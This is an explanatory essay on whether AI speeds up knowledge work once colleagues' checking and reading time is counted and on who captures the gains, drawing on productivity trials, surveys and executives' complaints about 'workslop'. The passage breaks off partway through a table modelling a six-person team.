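# Who gains when AI speeds up knowledge work: the people who create value, or everyone's workload

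## What an AI productivity gain is and who can end up with it

Knowledge work produces information or judgement, and includes writing, analysis, software, law, design and management. Generative AI, which is software that produces text, code or images from instructions, can do parts of this work quickly. It has become an ordinary office tool since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. Someone who uses it to write a report in one hour instead of two saves an hour. Economists and managers disagree about how much of that saving remains after counting the time other people spend reading, checking and answering the report, and about who benefits from what remains.

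Estimates of how many people use AI at work depend a good deal on how the question is put. Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, written for the polling firm Gallup, reported that 52% of US employees used AI in their role in the second quarter of 2026, most often for writing, editing and search. Of all employees, 30% used it at least a few times a week and 15% daily. Among people who work mainly at a computer, 79% used it, according to a poll of 1,068 workers covered in EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* (2026). Frequent use rises with seniority, from 26% of employees who manage nobody to 36% of managers and 51% of leaders, according to Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity*.

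The time workers spend using generative AI, and the time it saves them, are still modest. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports the May results of the GenAI Adoption Tracker, a national survey series. In those results, 45.2% of employed adults used generative AI for their jobs, but they used it during only 6.3% of all work hours, and the time saved equalled 2.2% of all work hours. In a 40-hour week, that is about 53 minutes averaged over all workers, or roughly two hours per user.

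### The net-gain sum

The *task-level gain* is the time saved, or the quality added, when a person uses AI on one task, before counting the effect on others. It is the part a user notices. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users told Gallup they spend less time searching and writing, while most noticed no change in collaboration or mental effort.

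The *net gain* is what remains after the user and everyone downstream have dealt with the result:

net gain = time the user saves − the user's own checking − extra time for recipients + value of better or additional output

The first three terms are in minutes. The last is usually in money or in some benefit to a client, so adding it to the others requires converting it to the minutes of paid time it is worth.

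Suppose a sender saves 60 minutes by having AI draft a report, then sends it unchecked. The draft is longer and vaguer than the sender's own would have been, so each reader needs 15 more minutes to get through it. The organisation gains 15 minutes if there are three readers but loses 30 if there are six, and the sender still feels 60 minutes faster. If the sender instead spends 20 minutes tightening the draft, and this cuts each reader's extra time to 5 minutes, the organisation gains 10 minutes even with six readers.

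| Readers | Net gain, unchecked | Net gain after 20 minutes of checking |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +30 minutes | +30 minutes |
| 3 | +15 minutes | +25 minutes |
| 4 | 0 | +20 minutes |
| 6 | −30 minutes | +10 minutes |

Checking saves time overall here once there are more than two readers. But only the readers save time, so a sender who considers only their own hours would never check.

Minutes are also a crude unit because some people's time costs more. If the sender earns $40 an hour and the three readers earn $120 each, the saving is worth $40 and the extra reading costs $90, so the organisation loses $50 even though the table shows a gain. AI can also save readers time by turning a rambling memo into a short one, and then each additional reader adds to the gain. The last term can make up for a loss of time. With six readers and no checking, the report is still worth having if it contains something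 that half an hour of paid time would not have bought otherwise.

Recipients lose time in two ways. The first is *work passed on*, which is effort that a sender avoids and a recipient has to make, such as deciphering, checking or redoing a document. Surveys of "workslop", a 2025 term for AI-generated work that looks finished but does not advance the task, are attempts to measure it. The second is volume. A manager who gets five more memos a week because memos have become easier to write also loses time, although no sender has avoided any effort. The sum includes both losses, but a rule about quality would only help with work passed on.

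Some of the cost arrives late. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, a mathematical model of office workflows, write the human time that one AI-assisted task consumes as

T = r + M × R

where r is the time spent reviewing the draft, M is 1 if an error gets past the reviewer and 0 if none does, and R is the time someone later needs to put the error right. They treat the drafting itself as costing people almost nothing. On average, then, the task takes the review time plus the chance of an escaped error multiplied by the average repair.

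If a job takes 60 minutes by hand but only 10 minutes of review with AI, the apparent saving is 50 minutes. But if one draft in ten contains an error that later takes three hours to fix, the average human time is 10 + 18 = 28 minutes and the true saving is 32. If 28% of drafts contain such an error, the saving disappears. Even at the one-in-ten rate, the user sees a 50-minute saving nine times out of ten, and the repair in the tenth case may fall to somebody else months later. This is one reason to expect people to overrate their own gains, and Bartolucci and Vivo cite research on organisations which found that they systematically do.

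### Where a positive net gain can go

A positive net gain can go to four groups. Workers can get it as higher pay, free time, or status, such as a reputation for good work that leads to a better job. Employers can get it as profit or as more output from the same staff. Customers get it if prices fall, and AI suppliers get some of it in fees.

If an employee whose work is worth $100,000 a year to a firm becomes 10% more productive, there is $10,000 to divide. In one possible split, the AI subscription costs $600, and the firm raises the employee's pay by $2,000, lowers its prices by $3,000 in total and keeps $4,400. *Pass-through*, the share of a productivity gain that reaches workers as higher pay, is then 20%. Because it counts only pay, pass-through is zero if the employee tells nobody about the AI and goes home early on Fridays instead, even though the worker has captured the gain. Workers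 do have room to do this. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), a study of Danish workplaces, found that about 40% of workers had used chatbots for work even where the employer neither encouraged it nor supplied tools or training.

Economic theory does not settle whether pay should rise at all. Humlum and Vestergaard name several things on which it depends. One is who drives the adoption: a worker who has learned the tool alone can take that skill to another employer and bargain with it, which is harder when the firm has bought and set up the system. Another is whether AI pushes the worker out of the more valuable tasks in the job. Some workers may also enjoy the job more with AI and accept the same wage for it, and where pay scales or collective agreements set wages, one person's productivity has little influence on them. (In the Danish payroll records, average earnings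 had not moved by the end of 2024.)

How people use the time they save hints at who gets the gain. Among the Danish chatbot users, 85% reported spending it on other job tasks. In a June 2026 survey of American small businesses, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation (2026) found that six in ten AI users who finish tasks faster put the time into more and better work. But in the poll of computer-based jobs that EconoTimes covered, only 26% of AI users said they applied saved time to extra work. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because "other job tasks" includes existing duties that a person was behind on, and "extra work" probably does not. In either case, if output rises but pay and free time do not, the gain has gone to the employer or its customers.

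A single firm can easily have both a captured gain and a heavier workload, though people often present them as alternatives. In a hypothetical law firm, ten junior lawyers each save five hours a week on drafting, 50 hours in all, while two salaried seniors who must approve every draft each spend nine hours more. The firm saves 32 hours a week overall, so it takes on more clients with the same staff and its owners earn more, but the two seniors now work evenings. The owners' account of AI as a success and the seniors' account of overload would both be accurate.

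Survey data fit this picture, though they do not prove it. For *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,275 American workers about AI in the summer of 2026. A third both used it at least monthly and said it saved them an hour a week or more, and half of all the hours saved went to 8% of workers. Among those who said almost everyone at their workplace used AI, 66% said their employer had expected more work from them since it became available, compared with 25% of those who said only a few colleagues used it.

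### How researchers try to measure it

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI, so a difference in speed or quality between the groups comes from the AI and not from who chooses to use it. This makes trials the best evidence on the task-level gain. Bartolucci and Vivo cite a review that puts productivity gains at around 20–60% in randomised trials and 15–30% in field experiments, which take place in real workplaces. But a trial usually stops when the participant hands in the work, so it doesn't measure the effect on the six readers.

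A difference-in-differences comparison measures how outcomes change for people who adopted AI and for similar people who did not. If adopters' pay rises by 6% and the others' by 5%, the estimated effect is one percentage point, assuming that pay in the two groups would otherwise have risen at the same rate. Humlum and Vestergaard applied this method to the official pay and hours records of workers who had answered their surveys, 25,000 of them in the latest round. The method works well for detecting changes in pay or hours, but if neither changes, it can't be used to distinguish a gain that went into profit from one that was used up by colleagues checking the work. The comparison is also harder to interpret when non-adopters have to read what adopters send them, because AI has then affected both groups. Humlum and Vestergaard found new AI-related tasks among people who had never used a chatbot.

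Activity telemetry is the record that software keeps of what its users do. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) draws on trillions of anonymised signals from the company's office programs. Such logs record volume and timing exactly, without relying on anyone's memory, but they do not show whether a document was needed or whether it helped its reader.

Self-report surveys are the cheapest and most common method. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), people who had used AI at work in the past week estimated how many more hours they would have needed without it. A quarter said less than one, 31% said one to two, 30% said three or more, 10% said AI had saved no time, and 3% said it had made their work take longer. Each answer is a guess about how long the work would have taken without AI, and covers only the respondent's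 own hours. Surveys can also collect information that logs and payroll files don't contain, such as what an employer has started to expect.

Simple comparisons within surveys are even riskier. Jones (2026), in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, found that AI users were already more likely to hold good jobs, so AI may not be the reason if they are happier or better paid than non-users. Among employees who use AI for seven or more purposes, 90% report a productivity benefit, compared with 45% of those who use it for one or two, but Gallup's Kemp warns that people who see more value in AI may look for more ways to use it.

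The evidence from all four methods is aging, because most of the trials and payroll studies date from 2023 to 2025 and concern chatbots that answered one request at a time. By late 2026 much of the work goes to *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps on their own. Microsoft counted 15 times as many active agents in its office software in March 2026 as a year earlier, although only 16% of the AI users it surveyed were advanced users who build agents into their work. METR, a nonprofit, rates AI systems by how long the tasks they can finish would take a human expert. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that the longest software tasks the best model completed half the time went from about five hours to about twelve (with an error range of 5 to 66) between two models released ten weeks apart.

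In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) described progress as still fast and getting harder to measure, so the older studies probably understate how much time a user can save today. Progress is uneven, though. METR's staff had AI models design new tests for AI and judged none of the designs useful, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). It is less clear whether the older studies also understate the net gain, because an agent that works for hours produces more work to check, and people still do most of the judging.

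There are three competing views of the overall effect. The first is that the gains are real and go to the people doing the work. The second is that AI multiplies useful work and busywork alike, so savings and costs grow together. The third is that the time saved is real but turns into more work, through a faster pace, a wider range of tasks or longer hours in the same job. The second view is mainly about the size of the net gain, while the third is about who gets it, which would remain an open question even if the net gain were very large.

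## The case that the gains go to the people doing the work

The optimistic view of AI at work rests on experiments that directly measure how much AI helps people with particular tasks. People with AI usually finish sooner and often do the work better. New or weaker performers tend to improve more than stronger performers on the same task, a pattern called the *levelling effect*. If this holds outside experiments, a beginner with AI can soon do what used to take months to learn, and so has more to offer an employer.

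Coupé and Wu (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, pooled the early studies and estimated an average gain of 17%. Experiments tended to find larger gains than non-experimental studies. Much of the argument that the gains go to the people doing the work rests on four studies. All four ran before 2025 on tools that are now obsolete, so they don't measure what AI can do today, but they are still useful for seeing who gained and what each study counted as a gain.

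### Customer-support agents with GPT-3

The clearest evidence of levelling predates ChatGPT. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) followed 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. From late 2020, the company gave some of them a tool that suggested replies during the chat, built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Agents could use or ignore the suggestions, and on average they followed 38% of them.

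The company did not give agents access at random. Only two people ran the training sessions, so members of the same team started months apart. This let Brynjolfsson and colleagues make a difference-in-differences comparison with agents who did not yet have the tool. The agents who got access were already better than the rest, and a comparison that ignores this puts the gain at 24%. Comparing agents with their own past results and allowing for growing experience lowers the estimate to 15%, an increase from about 2 solved problems an hour to 2.3. On average, customer ratings and the share of problems solved barely changed, so the extra speed did not come from worse service.

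The least skilled fifth of agents solved 36% more problems an hour, while the most skilled fifth solved no more than before and saw their resolution rate and customer ratings fall slightly. New agents with the tool did as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six. Some of this improvement seems to have come from learning, because when the tool failed, agents who had used it for a few months still got through chats faster than they had before they got it. Failures were rare, though, and those estimates are rough.

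The best agents gained the least from the tool. Its developers had trained it on past chats, with extra weight on those of top performers, which would explain why they had little to learn from it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that the suggestions also distracted these agents, or led them to accept an adequate reply instead of working out a better one. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, also found signs that AI can disrupt the work of top agents.

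Some of the benefit reached the workers. Customers were politer and asked for a supervisor less often, and fewer new agents quit. Managers estimated that bonuses made up 20 to 40% of an agent's take-home pay. The bonuses depended on targets such as chats per hour, so faster agents may have earned more. But the researchers had no data on pay, and the company could have raised the targets.

### Professional writing with ChatGPT

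In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang tested how ChatGPT affects writing work. In January and February 2023, they paid 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers, data analysts and managers, to do two short writing tasks typical of their occupations, such as a press release or a delicate email. Between the two tasks, half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and could use it for the second. The others signed up for an unrelated program, so that both groups had the inconvenience of signing up for something.

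The group offered ChatGPT took about 17 minutes on the second task, compared with 27 minutes for the other group. The ChatGPT group's work also scored higher, at 4.5 out of 7 against 3.8. Three professionals from the writer's own occupation graded each piece without knowing how the writer had produced it. The effect of using ChatGPT was probably larger than these differences, because a fifth of the people offered it didn't use it and some of the comparison group did.

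Almost everyone saved around ten minutes with ChatGPT. People who had done badly on the first task also gained one to two points on the second, while the grades of those who had done well stayed the same. The correlation between a person's first and second grades was 0.41 without ChatGPT and 0.14 with it, which means the first grade was a weaker predictor of the second when people used ChatGPT.

Strong and weak writers got similar grades largely because they were submitting ChatGPT's writing. A third of the group submitted its text unedited, and most of those who edited it spent two minutes or less. Their editing did not raise their grades, and raw ChatGPT output scored as well as what they handed in.

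Noy and Zhang paid most participants by the piece, with a bonus for quality, so their design let anyone who finished ten minutes early keep that time. A salaried employee who finished a press release ten minutes early would still be at work for those ten minutes.

### Consultants with GPT-4, including a task where it hurt

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) examined the question among highly skilled staff. The journal article is recent, but the experiment used the version of GPT-4 available in April 2023. The participants were 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, about 7% of the firm's consultants at that level. They worked without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and training materials on how to use it.

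Half of the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 small tasks, from brainstorming to a press release. Those with AI completed 12.2% more of the tasks, worked 25.1% faster and scored about 32% higher on quality. The quality gain varied with the grader. It was 30 to 34% when business graders scored the work and 17 to 19% when GPT-4 itself did. It was 12 to 14% when the graders were design students with footwear experience, who rated only the creativity of the initial ideas.

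The weaker half of the consultants improved by about 43% and the stronger half by about 17%, according to the 2023 draft figures that Lichtinger gives in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*. These figures probably exaggerate how much AI narrowed the gap, because they compare each person's score on a first task without AI to their score on a second task with it. Some consultants land in the weaker half through bad luck on the first task, and they would tend to do better on the second even without AI. Noy and Zhang avoid this problem by comparing weak writers who had ChatGPT with weak writers who did not.

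The other half of the consultants worked on a problem that the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. These consultants had to advise a chief executive on which of a company's brands could grow most, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer, and GPT-4 missed them if a consultant simply pasted everything in.

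| | Correct answers | Minutes spent | Minutes per correct answer | Rated coherence (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 | 45 | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 | 44 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 with training materials | 60% | 26 | 44 | 7.3 |

The third column of figures, which divides the time by the share of correct answers, is almost the same for all three groups, so AI made almost no difference to the number of correct answers per hour. But consultants with GPT-4 and the training materials produced nearly four times as many wrong answers per hour as those without AI, and in a real firm somebody would have to catch them.

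Wrong recommendations would be hard to catch. The people who rated coherence did not know the right answer, and they rated recommendations written with AI higher whether or not they were correct. By the study's estimates, a wrong recommendation written with AI scored around 7 for coherence, compared with around 6 for a correct one written without it. The training materials seem to have made the problem worse by raising coherence a little and lowering accuracy, though the drop in accuracy relative to GPT-4 alone is only weakly significant.

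Current models would probably solve that problem. Dell'Acqua and colleagues make a more lasting point with their term *jagged frontier*: AI can do one task well and another badly, even when a person would find them similarly difficult. These consultants were working within their own field and still could not tell which tasks AI would do well.

### Office workers with Microsoft Copilot

The fourth study, *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), examined ordinary working weeks rather than output. It followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. A random half received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant inside Microsoft's email, meeting and document programs. Three of the four researchers work for Microsoft. The study used Microsoft's activity logs, so it doesn't measure the quality of the work or compare strong and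 weak workers.

Time spent on email fell by an average of 1.3 hours a week across everyone offered Copilot, including people who hardly used it. It fell by 3.6 hours, or 31%, among people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks because they had received it. They answered about as many email conversations as before, and gained almost four hours a week of email-free time in blocks of at least half an hour.

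About 50 minutes of the weekly saving came from email outside regular working hours, so workers gained that as free time. The rest was saved during the working day, when an employer has a claim on the time.

People spent the same amount of time in meetings and did not produce significantly more or fewer documents. Dillon and colleagues attribute this to coordination, since people can handle their own inbox however they like but need everyone's agreement to shorten a meeting. The results are also evidence against the idea that AI immediately leads people to produce many more documents, at least with the Copilot of 2024. However, the typical participant had only one close colleague with Copilot, so nearly all their email still came from people without it. The results could be quite different in an office where everyone has such a tool.

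### Why economists count this as value, and what the experiments leave out

Economists treat an hour of work as a cost and the finished product as something somebody would pay for. If a press release of the same quality takes 17 minutes instead of 27, the ten minutes saved can go into producing something else, so there is more in total to share out.

This reasoning works best in the call centre. Customers bring a real problem, so the task is worth doing. They rate the service, and an answer that doesn't work lowers the share of problems solved. Agents work alone, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the quality of one agent's work does not directly affect other agents. The task-level gain should therefore be close to the net gain.

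A document is different because other people have to use it. Three graders marked each piece in Noy and Zhang's experiment, but they were strangers who marked up to 14 pieces in a session. None of them had to act on the piece or go back to the writer with questions. The tasks required no precise facts or knowledge of a particular company, and Noy and Zhang say that the need to check facts would reduce the time saved in real jobs. The researchers also chose the tasks, so participants couldn't decide that a press release wasn't worth writing.

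A grade given without knowing about the AI also doesn't reflect whether somebody put time and thought into the text, which real readers may care about. Noy and Zhang point out that a piece of writing used to be evidence of that effort. If readers no longer assume the effort was made, the same text may be worth less to them.

AI can also create work for people who never see the task. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (Hasan, Oettl and Samila, 2025) describes a tool at the bank Morgan Stanley that gives a financial adviser a meeting summary, a draft email and updated client records within seconds. These chores used to take half an hour. The tool depends on data systems that have to satisfy regulators, procedures for controlling the risk of errors, and staff who oversee it. Spread over many thousands of meetings, this supporting work may add little to each one, but an experiment that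 timed only the adviser would leave it out entirely.

Giving everyone the same fixed task also limits what a study can show about inequality. Lichtinger points out that junior and senior staff normally do different work, so more equal performance on a shared task does not show whether the gap between them will narrow.

### Experienced programmers who were slower than they thought

Early trials in programming had results similar to those of the other experiments. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) summarises three field experiments by Cui and colleagues, in which 4,867 developers completed 26% more tasks with an AI assistant, and less experienced developers gained more. A later trial by METR found that AI slowed experts down.

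In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who maintained public software projects. The developers typically had at least ten years of experience and had worked on their project for an average of five. They listed 246 tasks they wanted to do on their own code, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster.

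The slowdown may still be consistent with the levelling effect. These developers knew their code about as well as anyone could. The best support agents likewise already knew the best replies, and they did not solve significantly more problems an hour with AI. The size of the slowdown is uncertain because the study had only 16 developers, and the result applies to the AI tools of February to June 2025.

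METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including AI agents. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The results, published in February (METR, 2026), give the estimate for the returning developers as "a speedup of -18%". The minus sign means that their tasks took 18% less time with AI. Some later accounts have misread this, including *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming. It reports that the estimate for the original group was "essentially unchanged", which would only be true if 18% were a slowdown.

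The results are easier to compare as minutes for a job that would take 100 minutes without AI:

| | Minutes with AI | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, developers' forecast | 76 | |
| Early 2025, developers' belief afterwards | 80 | |
| Early 2025, measured | 119 | 102–139 |
| Late 2025, returning developers, measured | 82 | 62–109 |
| Late 2025, new developers, measured | 96 | 85–109 |

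Both of the later ranges include 100, so on these figures alone AI might have had no effect. METR thinks the true speed-up was larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. One participant compared it to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. Some developers declined to take part, although the trial paid $50 an hour for work they chose themselves. The lower pay may also have mattered, since the first trial had paid $150. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI.

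Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on half of a developer's tasks and 50% on the other half. If the tasks are all equally long, the average saving is 27.5%. But if the developer submits only tasks from the first half to a trial, the trial will measure a saving of 5%.

Other problems make it hard to know how far off the estimates are. Some developers did not finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others said the quality of their work differed with and without AI. People who ran agents had trouble reporting their hours because they did other things while an agent was working. METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much the speed-up has grown, but the *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that newer models appear to speed developers up materially.

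In an outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) found a speed-up of 6% over the whole sample and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save them at least an hour. The developer who gained most was 25% faster. To get a rough idea of what the missing tasks might add, TFD assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that AI helped those about as much as it helped the best cases in the data, which gave an overall speed-up of 20%. This cannot correct for tasks that nobody observed, which could be very different from those in the sample. Still, it suggests that a speed-up of about 20% is easier to defend from this trial than the doubling or tripling that many developers report.

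Those larger figures come from surveys. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much they gained from AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. METR had expected this gap, because AI leads people to take on tasks that have become quick but don't matter much, such as building an elaborate dashboard for a researcher's data. The dashboard might have taken days by hand, so it counts as a very large speed-up, even though nobody would have bothered to build it without AI.

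Even the figures for value may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed to be at least ten times as productive on two or more measures. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both were overstating the gain.

In the early-2025 trial, the gap between how much time developers thought AI saved them and how much it actually saved was about 40 percentage points. That figure comes from 16 people doing one kind of work with tools that are now old, so it shouldn't be subtracted from every survey result. Still, the trial shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI is helping them, so timed experiments support the optimistic view much better than people's impressions of their own speed do.

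Evidence on the agents of 2026 is harder to interpret. *Vibe Coding* cites Faros AI's activity logs from 22,000 developers. In those logs, individual gains continued in May 2026, but the time spent reviewing code grew several times faster. In November, *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of AI coding assistants, described the findings on developers' productivity as mixed.

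### Whether workers can keep what they gain

The experiments show that AI raises output on many well-defined tasks and often helps weaker performers most. The claim that the gains go to the people doing the work also assumes that higher output brings them more pay or free time, and there is much less evidence for that. Workers do want the tools. The median respondent in METR's survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. But METR treats that answer as weak evidence of what AI is worth, mainly because an employee's extra output belongs to the employer.

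Noy and Zhang write that higher productivity would raise wages only if employers compete for workers or workers have enough bargaining power to demand a share. In either case, there must not be too many newcomers who can now do the same job. If AI-written code still needs an expert to check it, experts become more productive but stay scarce, and their pay could rise. If basic knowledge is enough to check it, many more people can do the work, and pay could fall even though each person produces more.

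Levelling therefore helps some workers at the possible expense of others. A support agent who performs as well after two months as colleagues used to after six is better off, but six months of experience is now worth less to the company. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that firms might respond by hiring more beginners or by looking for AI that can replace them.

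## The case that AI multiplies useful work and busywork alike

People in the experiments on customer support, writing and consulting worked on tasks that somebody had already judged worth doing. Office workers choose much of what they produce, and some of it mainly makes work for other people, such as a status report that nobody acts on, a long email with a short point, or a code change that its sender hasn't read. If AI speeds up whatever a person already does, it will increase the output of people who create value and of people who make work for others. The best-known proponents of this argument are technology executives who use AI heavily themselves and don't see the argument as a reason to use it less.

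### Two executives on making work for colleagues

In the essay *Don't use AI to make work for humans*, Sam Schillace, a deputy chief technology officer at Microsoft, judges AI by its "return on effort". A job that AI cuts from an hour to five minutes has a very good return. He also used AI to produce, in about 20 minutes, a complex geothermal design that he could not have made without it.

Schillace also noticed that AI can save one person time while creating a lot of work for others. He had spent about ten minutes getting o1, a model that OpenAI released in late 2024, to write a paper about control systems for AI agents. Then he realised how much work it would be for everyone to read, and wondered whether he should build a demonstration instead. If 30 colleagues had each spent 20 minutes on the paper, they would have spent ten hours reading it in total.

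Schillace's other example is a company whose automated system pesters all the staff for status reports, then sends the chief executive a daily summary. He calls this "negative leverage", because one person can easily create a lot of work for many others. He accepts that the system may be worth having if the company runs better and the chief executive makes better decisions.

Tobi Lütke, who runs the e-commerce software company Shopify, made a similar complaint after pushing his staff to use AI. His April 2025 memo made AI use "a baseline expectation" and told staff to show that AI couldn't do a job before asking for more resources. Search Engine Journal's *Shopify CEO's Memo Marks A Pivotal Moment For AI In The Workplace* described the hope as a hundredfold increase in what people can accomplish. By September 2026, he was complaining about "slop grenades", Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Shopify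 CEO says employees' 'slop grenades' are making more work for everyone*.

Farnam Street's interview *Tobi Lütke* gives two examples of AI creating extra work for colleagues. In one, someone tells an AI agent to change some code and approves the result without really reading it, and the colleagues who review it find that it doesn't look right. In the other, someone receives a long email, recognises an AI's phrasing partway through, and pastes it into another AI to shorten it. Lütke said that lazy work, which used to mean too little output, now means too much. The problem extends beyond Shopify. Southern (2026), in *Shopify CEO Warns AI 'Slop Grenades' Shift Work To Coworkers*, points to rising demand on freelance marketplaces for people to clean up AI output.

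Lütke is still enthusiastic about AI. In the same interview he estimated that up to half of Shopify's proposed code changes now come from conversations with River, an AI agent in the company chat. He also described making a better tool for marking up screenshots by explaining what he wanted to an AI in a voice message and correcting it three times. He released the tool that night, and by morning other people had sent in six proposed additions. Somebody has to review those too, but they add to a tool that people evidently want.

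The same job can also produce both useful and useless work. Luis von Ahn, head of the language-learning company Duolingo, told *Fast Company* that of 1,000 stories written with AI, 20% might be "pure slop". That would leave 800 usable stories, but finding the other 200 means reading all 1,000, which takes about 83 hours at five minutes each.

In a 2025 *Harvard Business Review* article, Niederhoffer and colleagues at the coaching company BetterUp and at Stanford, who coined the term "workslop", attribute the difference between useful work and busywork to the user's attitude. They call workers "pilots" if they feel in control of their work with AI and are optimistic about it, and "passengers" if they score low on both. Pilots were more likely to use AI to be more creative, while passengers were more likely to use it to avoid doing work. Pilots also used AI at work about 75% more often, so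 AI may multiply their work more than passengers' work, which would count against the fear that busywork will grow fastest.

### Why the sender has little reason to stop

Someone who has to spend three hours writing a memo will usually ask whether it is worth the time. They consider only their own time, not their readers', but this still prevents many pointless memos. AI removes most of that barrier by making memos much faster to write.

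Suppose a memo would earn its author credit with the boss that the author values at about an hour of work. Writing it by hand would take three hours, so the author doesn't bother. With AI it takes 15 minutes, so the author writes it and sends it to 20 people, who each spend six minutes reading it. The company has spent two and a quarter hours on a memo that may be worth much less. Some of the new memos will be worth the time, since having to spend three hours also kept people from writing useful ones. But the author weighs only the 15 minutes against the credit, not the readers' time, and would make the same decision with 200 readers.

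Credit often depends on volume, because a manager can count documents or code changes at a glance but needs time to find out whether they helped anyone. Companies have also begun to assess AI use directly. In his memo, quoted by Willison (2025), Lütke announced that Shopify would add questions about AI use to performance and peer reviews, and Duolingo announced a similar policy the same year. Such questions may get reluctant staff to learn a useful tool, but they also reward the person who sends the unread code change. Lütke himself said in the 2026 interview that a metric stops being a good one once it becomes the objective.

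AI also makes weak work harder to recognise. Rushkoff, in *The value of the AI is not its ability to create product*, describes people who ask a chatbot to justify a speculative idea with case studies. The cases sound relevant but aren't, and they appear in slides that look final. A colleague can question a half-formed idea in two minutes of conversation, but in a finished presentation its flaws take longer to spot and are more awkward to criticise.

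Senders lose some standing when they are caught. Rushkoff thinks the slides make the presenter look foolish, and in the 2026 BetterUp and Stanford survey that Osmonbekov covers, recipients thought less of colleagues who had sent them workslop. This is some deterrent in a small team, where people need each other's goodwill, but probably a weaker one for a head-office department that sends forms to 5,000 people it will never meet. The survey also found that sending workslop was more common where the organisation encouraged AI use, although more AI use of every kind would produce the same pattern.

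### DORA's evidence that AI amplifies organisations

*State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), a report by Google's research group DORA, describes AI as an amplifier of the strengths of high-performing organisations and the dysfunctions of struggling ones. Google Cloud (2025) added in its announcement that AI doesn't fix a team.

The claim rests on interviews and a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025. DORA scored respondents on how much they relied on AI, trusted it and turned to it to solve problems. It then compared people who worked in similar conditions but had different scores. Heavier adopters reported better code, faster delivery and a larger share of their time on work they considered valuable. They also reported more instability, meaning more of their software releases failed or needed unplanned repairs. Burnout and friction were about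 the same.

More good output and more breakage is roughly what we would expect if AI acts as an amplifier. But the pattern is not very stable. A year earlier, DORA found that heavier adopters spent less of their time on valuable work and delivered software more slowly.

To test whether strong organisations gain more from AI than weak ones, DORA identified seven conditions that affect how AI adoption relates to performance. One is the quality of an organisation's internal data. Heavier AI use was associated with much better organisational performance where the data was excellent, but DORA could not establish any difference where it was very poor. Results for a clear company policy on AI were similar. In these comparisons, the weak organisations seem to have missed out on the benefits of AI rather than had their dysfunctions magnified. However, among teams that paid little attention to what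 their users needed, AI adoption was associated with worse team performance. This result fits the amplifier claim best, because a team doesn't benefit from building the wrong thing faster.

Another of the seven conditions is working in small batches, which means making small changes that colleagues can check quickly. Teams that worked this way reported smaller gains in individual effectiveness from AI than other teams, but larger gains in product quality. DORA's explanation is that people feel more effective with AI mainly because it lets them generate a lot of code quickly. If that is right, feeling productive is a poor guide to whether the work is useful.

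These findings all rely on what people reported about themselves and their employers. Respondents estimated their own "valuable work", so someone who writes long design documents can count those hours as valuable even if the readers wouldn't. DORA says that its results only compare people with one another and don't prove that AI caused the differences. 61% of respondents had never used AI agents, the tools behind many of Lütke's slop grenades.

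### A model of a six-person team

Simple arithmetic shows what must be true for AI to make a team worse off. Suppose worker A adds 10 units of value a week and takes up 2 units' worth of colleagues' time in reading, checking and answering. Five other workers, the Bs, each add 2 units and take up 3. A's net contribution is +8 and each B's is −1, so the team's net output is +3 units a week.

| | A | Each B | Team |
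|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | +8 | −1 | +3 |
| AI doubles everything | +16 | −2 | +6 |
| AI multiplies A by 1.2 and each B by 3 | +9.6 | −3 | −5.4 |
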